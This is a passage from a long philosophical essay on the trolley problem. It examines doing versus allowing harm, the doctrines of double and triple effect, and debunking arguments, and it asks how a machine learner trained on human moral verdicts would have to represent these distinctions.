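The condition is also a matter of degree. Suppose a bystander has to cross the one man's land to reach the switch, or borrow his nail file to work it. Thomson did not find it obvious that the bystander may go ahead, but others told her it was clear, and she accepted their view. If they are right, these rights must be too minor to matter here. In another of her cases, a mayor has promised hospital patients that no trolley will ever use an old track, and could now turn a trolley onto a patient having lunch there. Thomson was sure that the mayor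 may not do it, and was surprised that others disagreed.

The proposal fits many cases, but it has two weaknesses as an explanation. The first is that it doesn't explain why there should be an exemption, as Thomson admitted: "I do not find it clear why there should be an exemption". The second is that it leaves unclear which rights count as stringent. A shove is usually a small wrong, but on the footbridge it is a grave one because a trolley is coming. If we can include the trolley when we describe the shove, we should also be able to include it when we describe turning the trolley, and sending a trolley at a man looks like a grave infringement too.

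Most people don't seem to follow this principle either. In the collision case that Greene and colleagues tested, what threatened the five never threatened the man who was knocked off the footbridge, so the exemption doesn't cover his death. Yet participants rated the act about as acceptable as turning a trolley onto someone. They could be mistaken, but a learner that adopted Thomson's rule would be correcting human judgments in this case rather than summarizing them.

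### Quinn on harmful agency

In 1989, Warren Quinn redefined the distinction and defended it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quinn looks for the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, the agent does harm, and if it is a failure to prevent something, the agent allows it. The action can also be that of an object that serves the agent's purposes. Suppose you are on a train, hurrying to rescue people who are drowning, and you see a person tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run on because you want to reach the water. Quinn thinks that you kill the person, although you never move. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only let the person die.

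The definition again puts both standard cases on the same side, since throwing a switch and pushing a man are both actions that lead to a death. But a defender of the usual verdicts could use the train example to distinguish them. A bystander who leaves the switch alone to spare the man on the side track wants the trolley to stay on the main track, where it kills five people. If the trolley is serving the bystander's purpose, the choice is between killing five and killing one, and turning the trolley does less harm. Someone who refuses to push the man on the footbridge doesn't need the trolley to go one way or the other, because that man is safe wherever it goes.

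This would separate the cases elegantly, but it depends on a strained reading of what the bystander wants. Most people who refused to throw the switch would be glad if somebody stopped the trolley. By Quinn's own test, that suggests they let the five die rather than killed them. The argument also implies that whether the same inaction counts as killing depends on the motive behind it, so a bystander who froze in panic would have killed nobody.

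Quinn's defence of the distinction is more persuasive. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, you would have a say over whether others may destroy your body only when you stood to lose more than they stood to gain. But weighing the losses against the gains would already protect you then, so your say would add nothing. Quinn concludes that your body would be "not in any interesting moral sense" yours, and would belong to the community. To own it, you need a right against harm that can override others' greater needs.

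Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't show why negative rights in particular should have priority. We could also give people some say by ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. Fiona Woollard uses the idea of imposition to try to supply the missing reason. For something to be really yours, she argues, other people must not be free to damage it, and you must not always be obliged to use it for their benefit. The first requirement supports constraints on doing harm, and the second supports permission to allow it.

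If this reasoning succeeds, it applies equally to the man on the side track and the man on the footbridge, because each man's body is his own. Quinn's defence therefore counts against both acts, and it supports different verdicts only when combined with something like Thomson's exemption.

### Two drownings and a hidden assumption

James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. He used a pair of stories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and does nothing to save him. The stories are meant to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Rachels expects us to agree that Jones behaves no better than Smith. If so, he concludes, killing is in itself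 no worse than letting die, and typical killings must be worse for other reasons, such as the killer's motives.

Scott Hill objects to the argument on the grounds that the stories don't match, because Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, and Hill judges this man worse than the other two. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill treats the conflict between the two sets of cases as a problem for both sides, because at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken and each side needs to explain the other's mistake.

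Kamm doubts the verdict itself. She thinks that we could permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the boy back to life.

In reply, Quinn grants that Smith and Jones are equally bad. He understands the distinction as a claim about how much it takes to justify an act, and neither man has any justification. The police can acquire a right to enter your home without permission more easily than your neighbours can, but an unjustified police raid may be at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by a neighbour. In the same way, killing can require a stronger justification than letting die even though Smith and Jones deserve equal blame. This reply matters for the trolley cases, where the agents mean well and we want to know whether saving five people is enough justification.

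The third objection applies to the whole method of arguing from matched pairs. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) challenged the assumption that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption depends on another, that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate positive and negative contributions from its features. Kagan asks why it should be a sum rather than a product or some other function. He also points out that someone could construct a pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die, so the method used to show that the difference has no weight could also show that it has a great deal.

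Kagan's objection shows that we cannot conclude that the distinction never makes a difference just because it makes none in one pair of cases. It does not establish that killing is worse than letting die. It also works against people who defend the distinction with a pair of cases they have chosen themselves, and against anyone who expects the trolley cases to show how much a feature matters in every case.

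### Why fixed weights fail

Some learners do exactly what Kagan criticized. They score an act *x* by adding up fixed weights for its features:

*S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)*

Let *fₖ* be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die. If two acts differ only in that feature, their scores differ by *wₖ*, whatever the other features are. Rachels's pair then requires *wₖ* to be zero. In a case of Kamm's, a trolley is heading for five people and could be turned onto five others. Five people die either way, yet it seems clear that a bystander must not turn it, which requires a weight other than zero. The public appears to agree with Kamm, since only about a quarter of Sheskin and Baumard's participants approved of turning a trolley from one person onto another.

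A learner trained on both kinds of verdict would settle on a compromise. It would judge Smith a little worse than Jones, and it might make the objection to turning the trolley too weak. More examples would not help, because no single weight for killing fits both cases. The learner would need a term for the combination of killing and motive, so that killing could count heavily when the agent is trying to help and hardly at all when the agent intends murder either way.

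The Smith and Jones verdict has less drastic explanations. Both men may have acted so badly that people don't notice a real moral difference between them. Or, if Quinn is right, people may be reporting how much blame each man deserves, while in the trolley cases they report what a person is permitted to do. A training set that used one label for both kinds of answer would make the moral judgments appear to conflict when they don't.

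The combination problem also arises for features that do separate the switch from the footbridge. Greene and colleagues found an example when they sorted the ratings from the 2006 study by muscular force and the role of the death, which gave four averages. If the four averages are weighted equally, the best additive rule misses each one by about 0.24 points, and it rates acts like the push as more acceptable than people do.

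One could save the adding-up model by changing what it adds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value. He suggests that when our values don't seem to add up, we should revise our view of what the basic values are. A learner could likewise replace "kills" with "kills when the alternative is to let others die", and "uses force" with "uses force on someone whose death the plan needs". The sums would then be right, but the complexity would have moved into the learner's list of features, and someone would still have to justify each new feature.

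### Thomson's reversal

In 2008 Thomson gave up the verdict that had made her version of the problem famous. In *Turning the Trolley* she argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, and Kamm both reconstruct the argument, which begins with a bystander who has three options:

1. do nothing, and let five people die;
2. turn the trolley to the right, and kill one workman;
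3. turn it to the left, and be killed.

Giving up your life for the five would be admirable, but morality doesn't require it, so you may decline the third option. Thomson argues that if you decline it, you may not choose the second. She holds that, other things being equal, if A wants to do a good deed and can bear its cost, "A may do that good deed only if A pays the cost himself." Taking a stranger's wallet to make a donation you would rather not pay for yourself is wrong for the same reason. So a bystander who will not die for the five must let them die.

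Next, Thomson removes the third option, which restores the ordinary switch case. Most of us would not have turned the trolley on ourselves if we could. She concludes that we can't "decently" regard ourselves as entitled to impose on the workman a sacrifice that we would have refused to make. For the few heroic people who would have made it, she adds that the workman may not be a hero, doesn't have to be one, and has not agreed to die.

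Thomson argues that the driver is different because if he fails to steer, he kills five people and so does them an injustice. He must turn the trolley onto the one, and if he could turn it so that it killed only himself, he would have a duty to do that. This brings her back to Foot's view. The bystander may not turn the trolley or push the man, and the surgeon may not operate, because each would be killing one person when the alternative is to let five die. Thomson thought this left no trolley problem to solve.

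Her reversal is the main philosophical case for merging the two verdicts by forbidding both acts. It has the kind of coherence a learner might seek, since one principle covers the driver, surgeon, bystander and footbridge cases.

### Replies to Thomson

Shaver accepts that a bystander who would not die for the five may have a flawed character, but denies that this makes turning the trolley wrong. Suppose you could save five people by blackening one of your toenails, and you refuse. Shaver thinks you are required to blacken someone else's toenail if that is the only other way to save the five, even if you can't decently regard yourself as entitled to do it. Likewise, a president who once dodged the draft might still be right to introduce a draft.

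A supporter of Thomson could answer that everyone has a duty to sacrifice the toenail but not their life. Shaver considers this version too, and finds no reason why your freedom to refuse a sacrifice should make it wrong to impose it on someone else. He adds that we are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than we are of the principle that would forbid it, though this will not persuade someone who already doubts that the bystander may turn it.

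Kamm's best counterexample involves no killing. You have a spare life preserver and can save either one drowning person or five others. You may throw it to the five, even though the one does not consent to drown. Yet if you needed the life preserver yourself, you would be allowed to keep it and let the five drown. So you may sometimes impose a loss on another person that you would not accept for yourself and that he has no duty to accept. Thomson could reply that killing someone is worse than failing to save him, which is true on her view. But then her argument would depend on the wrongness of killing, and the comparison between what we ask of ourselves and what we impose on others would add little.

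Kamm distinguishes imposing a sacrifice on people from demanding that they volunteer for it. A bystander who would not volunteer has no standing to tell the workman that he ought to. This doesn't make it wrong for the bystander to turn the trolley, and Kamm thinks the workman may then send it back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick makes a similar point about the comparison with theft. Stealing for charity is an ordinary wrong, and your reluctance to give your own money doesn't excuse it. The switch case is exceptional because you cannot be morally required to give up your life, but the reasons to reduce the number of deaths remain.

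The argument from self-sacrifice also applies poorly to an artificial agent, because a machine with no life to lose cannot be unwilling to give it up. Kamm has suggested that moral reasons based on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to machines without subjective experience, whereas reasons based on the victim's status would. Thomson's point about the workman's consent would apply to a machine as much as to a person.

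These replies seriously weaken the argument from what we would do ourselves, but they leave another route to the same conclusion. If Quinn is right that people have authority over their own bodies, then killing one person to save five needs a special justification. Thomson offered one in her 1985 exemption without explaining why the exemption should exist. Someone could reasonably treat the permission to turn the trolley as an unsupported exception and drop it. They would then have to decide about another of Kamm's cases, in which you put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else. Kamm thinks this is permissible. If they agree, they need to explain why protecting the five with a shield is permissible when protecting them with a switch is not.

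Forbidding both acts would not remove the need for a distinction between ways of killing, either. Thomson's 2008 view relies on the principle that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. As Kamm points out, this implies that a driver who cannot steer should topple the fat man into the trolley's path. Anyone who rejects this but lets other drivers steer into one person has to explain why steering is acceptable and toppling is not. This is the same contrast as between the switch and the footbridge, except that both drivers would otherwise kill five.

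## Judging the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect

A driver who steers onto a side track doesn't need the person standing there in order to save the five, whereas a driver who topples a man off a bridge needs his body to stop the trolley. The doctrine of double effect treats this difference as morally important. The doctrine applies to bystanders as well as drivers, so it might justify different verdicts in the switch and footbridge cases, even though both involve killing one person to save five.

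### The conditions of double effect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, philosophers credit the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who discussed killing in self-defence in the thirteenth century. Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who kills an attacker may intend only to save his own life. The defence becomes unlawful if he uses more violence than he needs.

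In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions that an act with a good and a bad effect must meet. They apply to the two cases as follows:

| Condition | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good or indifferent in itself | Met: there is nothing wrong with turning a trolley as such | Disputed: some shoves are harmless, but this one looks like an assault |
| The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one | Met: the bystander only wants the trolley off the main track | Disputed: the agent wants the trolley to hit the man, but may not want him to die |
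| The bad effect does not produce the good one | Met: the five are safe once the trolley turns | Not met, if the bad effect includes the collision, which stops the trolley |
| There is a proportionately serious reason | Met, if saving five is reason enough to cause one death | The same, since the numbers are the same |

The condition about proportion can't separate the cases. A defender also shouldn't rely on the condition about the act in itself, because calling the shove an assault assumes the verdict the doctrine is supposed to explain. The argument against pushing therefore depends on the two conditions about intention and means.

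The usual test for whether harm is a means is to imagine the case without the victim. The bystander would still turn the trolley, with relief, if the side track were empty, but with nobody on the footbridge to push, the five would die.

The traditional Catholic form of the doctrine includes an absolute ban on killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions hold only that harm as a means needs a stronger justification than equal harm as a side effect. In the scoring used earlier, *B* was the value of having one person die instead of five and *K* the weight against killing. The secular versions add a further weight *M* against using someone's death as a means, so pushing is permissible only if *B − K − M* is above zero. Saving enough people would make pushing permissible under these versions, but not under the absolute ban. Both kinds of doctrine can give the usual verdicts when one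 death would save five people, so a learner that saw only such cases could not tell them apart.

An act can be impermissible even if the harm it causes is only a side effect. Foot showed this with a gas that would save five patients but kill a sixth, and Kamm adds a bomb that would stop the trolley but kill a bystander with a flying fragment. The bystander's death would be a side effect of saving five people, but Kamm thinks nobody may set off the bomb. If she is right, the doctrine may explain why the push is wrong, but something else has to explain why turning the trolley is acceptable.

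### Why using someone might be worse

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defends the doctrine on what he calls vaguely Kantian lines. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. Quinn argues that choices that break the doctrine involve not only harm but also an offensive presumption that the victim "is available for one's purposes". The person who pushes the man off the footbridge uses him to stop the trolley, whereas the bystander at the switch has no use for the man on the side track, who is simply in the trolley's path.

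The two men's objections differ in what the five lose if the agent gives in. If the man on the footbridge refuses and the agent respects that, the five die, but they would also have died if he had stayed at home that day. If the man on the side track gets his way, the five die when the agent would have saved them had that man been somewhere else, so it is harder to see why he should have a veto.

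The comparison gives a reason to treat the cases differently, though perhaps not a large one. Both men die for the sake of others without having agreed to it, and the man on the side track may not feel respected by a plan that goes ahead as if he weren't there. The argument also does not settle whether saving five lives outweighs the difference.

The intention to harm can't by itself explain why using the man on the footbridge is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surgeons amputate limbs as a means of saving lives, and that a dentist may probe until it hurts in order to find the bad tooth. Those patients benefit from the harm and have normally consented to it, whereas the man on the footbridge neither benefits nor consents.

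Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that the doctrine makes sense only as part of natural law theory, in which life is one of several basic goods that reason directs us to protect. On this view, a person who chooses to destroy such a good, even as a means, sets their will against it and shapes their own character accordingly, while someone who accepts its loss as a side effect does not. Moschella adds that nobody could obey an absolute ban on causing such losses, since even turning down dinner with friends to finish a paper does some damage to friendship. That is a good reason not to forbid all harmful side effects, but it doesn't help much with the Switch case, because a person can easily obey a rule against causing foreseen deaths by leaving the switch alone.

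### The loop

Thomson's best-known objection to the doctrine is the loop case. The side track loops back to the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the man on the side track and stops. By the usual test, his death is as much a means as the death on the footbridge. Thomson still thought the bystander may turn the trolley, because she found it hard to believe that an extra bit of track could make such a moral difference.

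In Thomson's version, the loop works in both directions, so if the five were absent, the trolley would run round it and kill the one man from behind. The five are therefore shielding him, and Michael Costa has argued that this partly explains why turning the trolley seems acceptable. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) and *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (Otsuka 2008) both remove this complication by stipulating that without the five, the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main line.

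A defender of double effect could forbid turning the trolley in the loop case. Otsuka reports that most moral philosophers who have expressed a view think turning it is permissible, but that the public split about evenly on a similar case in an online survey. In the 42-country survey, however, a clear majority chose to turn the trolley. Support for turning is still weaker than in the ordinary switch case, and someone with a good argument for the doctrine could reasonably trust that argument over the majority's judgment.

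The other option is to say that using the man in the loop is hard to justify, but that saving five lives is enough to justify it. Liao notes that Quinn's view allows this, because Quinn asked only for more offsetting benefit when the agent uses the victim. But if saving five is enough in the loop, it should also be enough on the footbridge, where *B*, *K* and *M* are all the same. The role of the death therefore can't explain all three verdicts by itself, and anyone who permits turning the trolley in the loop but forbids the push needs a further difference between the two cases. That difference could be that the push creates a new threat, or that the man has a right against being shoved.

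### Turning the trolley because it will hit him

Kamm tries to defend the three verdicts by denying that the bystander in the loop intends the collision. In her doctrine of triple effect, she distinguishes doing something *in order that* an effect will occur from doing it *because* the effect will occur. In her example, which Liao sets out, the hosts of a party want to have fun, but would not hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. So they hold the party partly because the guests will clean up, but not in order to get them to clean up.

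Kamm analyses the loop in the same way. The bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new problem, since the trolley will now come at them from behind, but the man's body will stop it. The bystander goes ahead because the trolley will hit the man, not in order to hit him. The person on the footbridge can't offer this defence, because the only purpose of the push is to put the man in front of the trolley.

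Her analysis conflicts with a common test for intention, under which you intend an effect if you would refuse to act without it. Kamm rejects that test because it would wrongly imply that the hosts intend to make their guests feel indebted. She relies instead on three signs of intention adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend an effect look for ways to achieve it, try another way if one fails, and avoid plans that conflict with it. The bystander in the loop need not look for ways to hit the man. If the trolley were about to jump over him, the bystander need not give it an extra push to make it hit him. And the bystander could consistently turn the trolley and then try to pull the man clear.

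Liao answers with a case set at a party. A guest's mortal enemy asks for a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains some he is deathly allergic to. The guest sees the opportunity and passes the tray. The guest has not looked for ways to kill the enemy and may not try again if the enemy leaves the nuts alone, yet plainly intends his death. So a person can intend an effect without showing the signs that Kamm describes.

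The aim that Kamm attributes to the bystander is an even greater difficulty. Nobody has reason to protect five people from a trolley in front of them if it will kill them from behind a moment later. Liao therefore thinks that the bystander must be aiming to stop the trolley from hitting them at all, which requires the collision. Pruss (2022) criticizes Kamm's use of the distinction in the same way, although he wants to keep the distinction itself for theological purposes. Kamm's distinction may well be sound for the party hosts, because the fun is worth something even before anyone cleans up, but it doesn't fit the loop case.

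Otsuka mentions a harder case for it, which comes from Derek Parfit. The bystander turns the trolley onto a loop, where it presses a lever that drops a man from a bridge into its path. Parfit reported that Kamm thought this permissible too. As in the footbridge case, a man falls from a bridge, and the five survive only because his body stops the trolley. Otsuka very much doubts that anyone will find a way to distinguish the loop cases from the footbridge case.

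### Does the agent need the man to die?

The agent on the footbridge needs the man's mass to stop the trolley, and the plan would work equally well if the man survived. The agent could therefore sincerely say that the death was no part of the plan. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the intended effect and the death are so close that it seems absurd to separate them.

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect usually condemn a terror bomber, who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender, and excuse a tactical bomber, who destroys a military target and foresees the same number of civilian deaths. But Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to *seem* dead until the government surrenders, so he need not strictly intend their deaths. Foot suggested treating a death as intended when it is close enough to what the agent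 strictly intends. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, replies that Aquinas's followers could then no longer use the doctrine to justify their central example, killing in self-defense. Someone who stops an attacker with a flame-thrower at close range may want only to incapacitate him, but the attacker's death is just as close to what the defender intends.

Some defenders accept the narrow account. Moschella holds that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the blast, not to die, even if his death is certain. By the same reasoning, someone who pushes the man off the footbridge intends only for the man's body to stop the trolley. The objection to the push would then need another basis, perhaps the requirement of fairness, which Moschella also recognises.

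Quinn's solution was to revise the doctrine so that it prohibits what he calls harmful direct agency. In such cases, the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and the victim is harmed as a result. The harm need not be useful. Pushing the man off the footbridge qualifies because the agent deliberately puts him in the trolley's path, but turning the trolley in the switch case does not, because the bystander does not intend to involve the man on the side track in anything.

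McMahan thinks this is the right kind of solution but covers too much. If you ask your rich uncle to run out in the rain and close your car windows, and lightning kills him, you have involved him in your plans with a harmful result. So have you if you summon someone for jury duty, since this restricts her liberty. Quinn had dealt with such cases by limiting the doctrine to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent's intention. McMahan objects that the doctrine then doesn't apply to a nephew who sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike. The nephew's request violates no right, but his hope makes it much worse.

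McMahan therefore rewrites the definition. An agent engages in potentially harmful direct agency by intending to involve a person in a plan and intending an effect on that person which

1. is itself bad for the person,
2. is bad for the person under another description that the agent believes applies, or
3. will, as the agent believes, be enough to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one.

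The push meets the last of these conditions, since the agent intends the trolley to hit the man and believes that this will kill him. So does the loop, if the bystander intends the collision. The definition no longer covers the innocent request to the uncle, because a one-in-a-million risk is not a high probability. It still covers jury duty, so McMahan adds "nullifiers", which cancel the usual objection. These include the victim's consent, the victim's guilt, and the fact that the agent intends for someone only what is already that person's duty.

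Some of these additions are more suspect than others. Consent and guilt matter to many moral questions that have nothing to do with double effect, so McMahan had reason to include them regardless of his examples. The threshold for risk is less satisfying, because he introduces it just when he needs it to handle the uncle case and does not say how high a probability has to be. To explain the revised links between intention and harm, he says that intending the collision is morally equivalent to intending the death because the agent knows that one will bring the other. But the bystander at the switch has the same knowledge about the death on the side track, so the difference between the two agents must be that only one of them has a use for the victim, as Quinn thought.

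### Whether intentions affect permissibility

McMahan writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) that until about forty years earlier, most moral philosophers accepted that an agent's intention can affect whether an act is permissible. Thomson and T. M. Scanlon are among those who have challenged this. Thomson's example is a dying patient who wants a painkiller that will relieve his pain but also kill him. She argues that it would be absurd if the doctor's permission to give it depended on whether the doctor meant to relieve the pain *by* killing him or merely foresaw his death. Holton, in *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect*, sets out a legal version of the argument, in which a doctor asks whether it would be legal to inject a lethal dose and is told that this depends on what the doctor would intend.

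In the first part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon imagines a prime minister whose commander asks whether a planned raid would be permissible. The raid will destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken support for the war. The prime minister would not reply that it depends on what the commander will be intending as the bombs fall. Scanlon thinks the doctrine of double effect seems attractive because we use moral principles both to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. On his view, intentions matter to the criticism, and we wrongly conclude that they also matter to the decision. He developed this case further in a 2008 book.

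The switch case seems to support him. In one of Kamm's variations, the driver turns the trolley only because his enemy is standing on the side track. We would think badly of the driver, but it is still permissible for him to turn the trolley.

Scanlon has more trouble with a hospital case of his own. A doctor may withhold a scarce drug from one patient to cure five others with it, but may not withhold it so that the patient will die and leave organs for five others. The doctor does the same thing to the patient in both cases and saves the same number of people, so the intention seems to make the difference. Scanlon replies that the need to treat five other patients justifies an exception to the duty to give someone a drug, whereas the need for organs does not. This may be correct, but it leaves unexplained why the need for organs doesn't count. Likewise, someone who follows Scanlon has to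 explain why saving five justifies an exception to the rule against killing at the switch but not on the footbridge. His criticism removes one explanation of the difference but doesn't show that there is no other.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that the critics misunderstand how the doctrine uses intention. He reformulates it by distinguishing types (kinds of thing) from tokens (their particular instances), so that permissibility does not depend on a particular agent's character. One way to develop this idea is to ask whether any acceptable plan could justify the act. Such a plan exists for turning the trolley, even if the person at the switch hates the man on the side track. None exists for pushing the man off the footbridge, because every plan to save the five by pushing him uses him as a means.

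This handles the doctor and the driver, but it also implies that a nephew does nothing impermissible when he sends his uncle out to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. An innocent plan could justify the same act. McMahan's example persuades only those who think that the nephew's act, and not just his character, is worse.

### Principles without intention

If the agent's actual state of mind is irrelevant, we can try to state the distinction in terms of causes. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm is a detailed attempt. She starts by observing that in the switch case, the trolley's moving away from the five constitutes their being safe from it, rather than causing it. Roughly, she permits harm that results from the rescue itself or from something that constitutes the rescue in this way. She forbids harm that is a mere causal means to the rescue or that results directly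 from such a means.

In one of her examples, five people are sitting on a large turntable, and we may swing them out of the trolley's way even though their weight in the new position will start a rockslide that kills someone. In another, it is impermissible to send in a second trolley to knock the first one off course if it will run somebody over on the way. That death would be a side effect, so double effect has no special objection to it, but it comes directly from a mere means. Pushing the man off the footbridge is impermissible because the collision is a mere means to saving the five.

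Kamm suggests that her principle might permit turning the trolley in the loop case, because turning it removes every threat that the five faced before the bystander acted. The collision with the man only protects them from a new threat that the turning created. The principle would forbid turning the trolley if a deadly tractor were also heading for the five and the man's body would stop the tractor once the trolley had hit him. Turning the trolley would then leave one of the original threats in place and use the man to remove it.

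Kamm then finds a case that her principle gets wrong. The tractor is still coming, but as the trolley turns away it will press a switch that stops the tractor, and the man on the side track will die only as a side effect. It seems permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley. Yet the five are still in mortal danger when the trolley turns, so the turning does not have the relation to their safety that the principle requires. Kamm concedes that the principle requires too close a connection, and that she had generalized from too few kinds of case.

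The collision case raises another problem, which she does not discuss. The run to the switch is a mere means to turning the trolley, and it directly kills the man on the narrow footbridge, so Kamm's principle seems to forbid it. Double effect fits people's more lenient judgment better, because hitting the man does not help the runner turn the trolley.

Kamm suggests that her principle may rest on the difference between *substituting* one person for others as the victim, which is permissible, and *subordinating* one person to others, which is not. This idea is promising, but she leaves it largely undeveloped, and it is hard to see how it would support all the details of her principle. For example, she would permit a harmless gas that shifts the air and carries deadly germs to another patient, but not a gas that poisons the patient directly, even though in both cases the patient dies as a side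 effect of treating the five.

A simpler principle would require a stronger justification for saving people by a process that needs another person's body. It applies the usual test for a means to the facts of the case instead of the agent's plan. The philosopher Alec Walen has developed an account that leaves out intention and draws on the comparison with the victim's absence, while Victor Tadros defends a principle against using people as means in which intention still plays a role. The simple causal principle would require the stronger justification in the loop and footbridge cases but not in the switch or collision cases. Otsuka regards it as an open question whether any principle that ignores states of mind could separate the loop from the footbridge better than triple effect does.

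### What a learner would have to know

The principles give different verdicts and require different information to apply. In the table, "special objection" means that the act needs more justification than one that causes equal harm as a side effect.

| Principle | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect, counting only what the agent strictly needs | Permitted | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | The exact content of the agent's plan |
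| Direct agency (Quinn, McMahan) | No special objection | Special objection | Special objection | The plan and, for McMahan, the agent's beliefs about harm and any nullifiers |
| Triple effect (Kamm) | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Which of the agent's reasons are aims and which are conditions |
| Principle of Permissible Harm (Kamm) | Permitted | Probably permitted | Forbidden | Whether the harm comes from the rescue itself or from a mere means |
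| Causal means principle | No special objection | Special objection | Special objection | Whether the rescue would work without the victim |

The causal means principle is the easiest to apply to a written case. A learner that understands reasonably well how trolleys and bodies behave can remove the victim from the story and work out whether the five still survive, without guessing at anybody's reasons. Triple effect is the hardest to apply, because two bystanders could make the same movement with the same expectations and differ only in whether the collision was their aim or a condition for acting.

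When an agent is mistaken about the facts, what happens can differ from what the agent planned. A bystander who doesn't know that the side track loops back will use the man's body to stop the trolley without planning to. To judge that bystander fairly, a learner would need to know what the bystander believed. The problem is smaller when the learner is choosing its own action, because it already has to rely on its own beliefs about what will happen.

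Training the learner on people's judgments of whether the agent intended the death would be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. It gives the example of someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. We may be inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death, but not that the bystander who saves five people did, although neither needed the man to be on the track. A learner trained on such labels would find that "intended" deaths are nearly always wrong, partly because people's moral verdicts had already influenced the labels. Checking whether the plan would still work without the victim avoids most of this problem.

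Kamm acknowledges that philosophers reach the more elaborate principles by proposing one for a few basic cases, finding a counterexample, revising the principle and repeating the process. They ask whether the principle reflects anything of moral importance only after it fits the cases. An explanation found this late can still be correct, but we should have more confidence in a clause that someone could have had reason to accept before hearing about the case it was added to handle. The exception for consent passes this test, as does the idea that people are not there for others to use. The claim that the bystander in the loop only wants to prevent a collision from the front fails it, because there is little reason to accept that claim except to preserve the verdict.

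A learner that kept only the better-supported parts would have a reason to treat the push as harder to justify than the switch. It would also have to treat turning the trolley in the loop as harder to justify than the switch, and as hard to justify as the push unless it found some other objection to the push. It would refuse to turn the trolley in the loop if it gave enough weight to the objection to using people, and otherwise it would permit all three acts.

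## Deciding whether the intuition against pushing can be trusted

People object more strongly to using someone's death as a means when the agent uses muscular force, which could explain why many permit turning the trolley in the loop case but forbid the push. But few moral theories treat muscular force as important. Some writers have therefore made debunking arguments, which challenge the judgment that pushing is wrong by appealing to the process that produces it.

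### The debunking argument

The psychologist Joshua Greene, who led the experiments with the pole and the trapdoor, explains the asymmetry with a dual-process theory, in which two kinds of mental process compete to determine a moral judgment. One is fast, automatic and emotional, and tends to produce deontological judgments, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The other is slower and more deliberate, and tends to produce consequentialist judgments, which depend only on results. The thought of pushing a man to his death causes a strong emotional reaction, which usually outweighs the calculation of lives saved. Because the thought of throwing a switch doesn't cause such a strong reaction, people judge that case by the number of lives saved.

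The theory only describes how people judge. To draw a moral conclusion from it, one needs an argument like this:

1. People judge the push more harshly than the switch largely because it involves personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference in itself.
3. If a judgment depends on something that makes no moral difference, we should give it less weight.
4. Therefore, we should give less weight to the judgment that pushing the man is wrong.

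Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, uses evolution to support the first two premises. For most of our history, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. Singer thinks we evolved quick emotional responses to this kind of violence, but not to diverting trains, which has been possible for only a century or two. He sees no moral salience in the fact that a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

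The second premise is also plausible without the evolutionary story. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) imagines a friend who calls from the tracks to ask for moral advice. You would probably not reply that it depends on whether he has to push the man or can use a switch. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people who notice that force influenced their judgments often reject it as morally irrelevant. One participant, to whom pulling a line had seemed more passive, wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling".

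That participant seems to have decided that pulling the line was worse than it had looked, not that pushing was better. The second premise allows either correction, since it implies only that two acts that differ only in force deserve the same verdict. Someone who shares Thomson's later view could accept all three premises and still forbid both acts. Singer therefore needs a separate argument to show that the push is permissible. He argues that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, that this is why we should throw the switch, and that the same reasoning applies to the footbridge because there is no morally relevant difference between the cases.

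### What the brain scans can show

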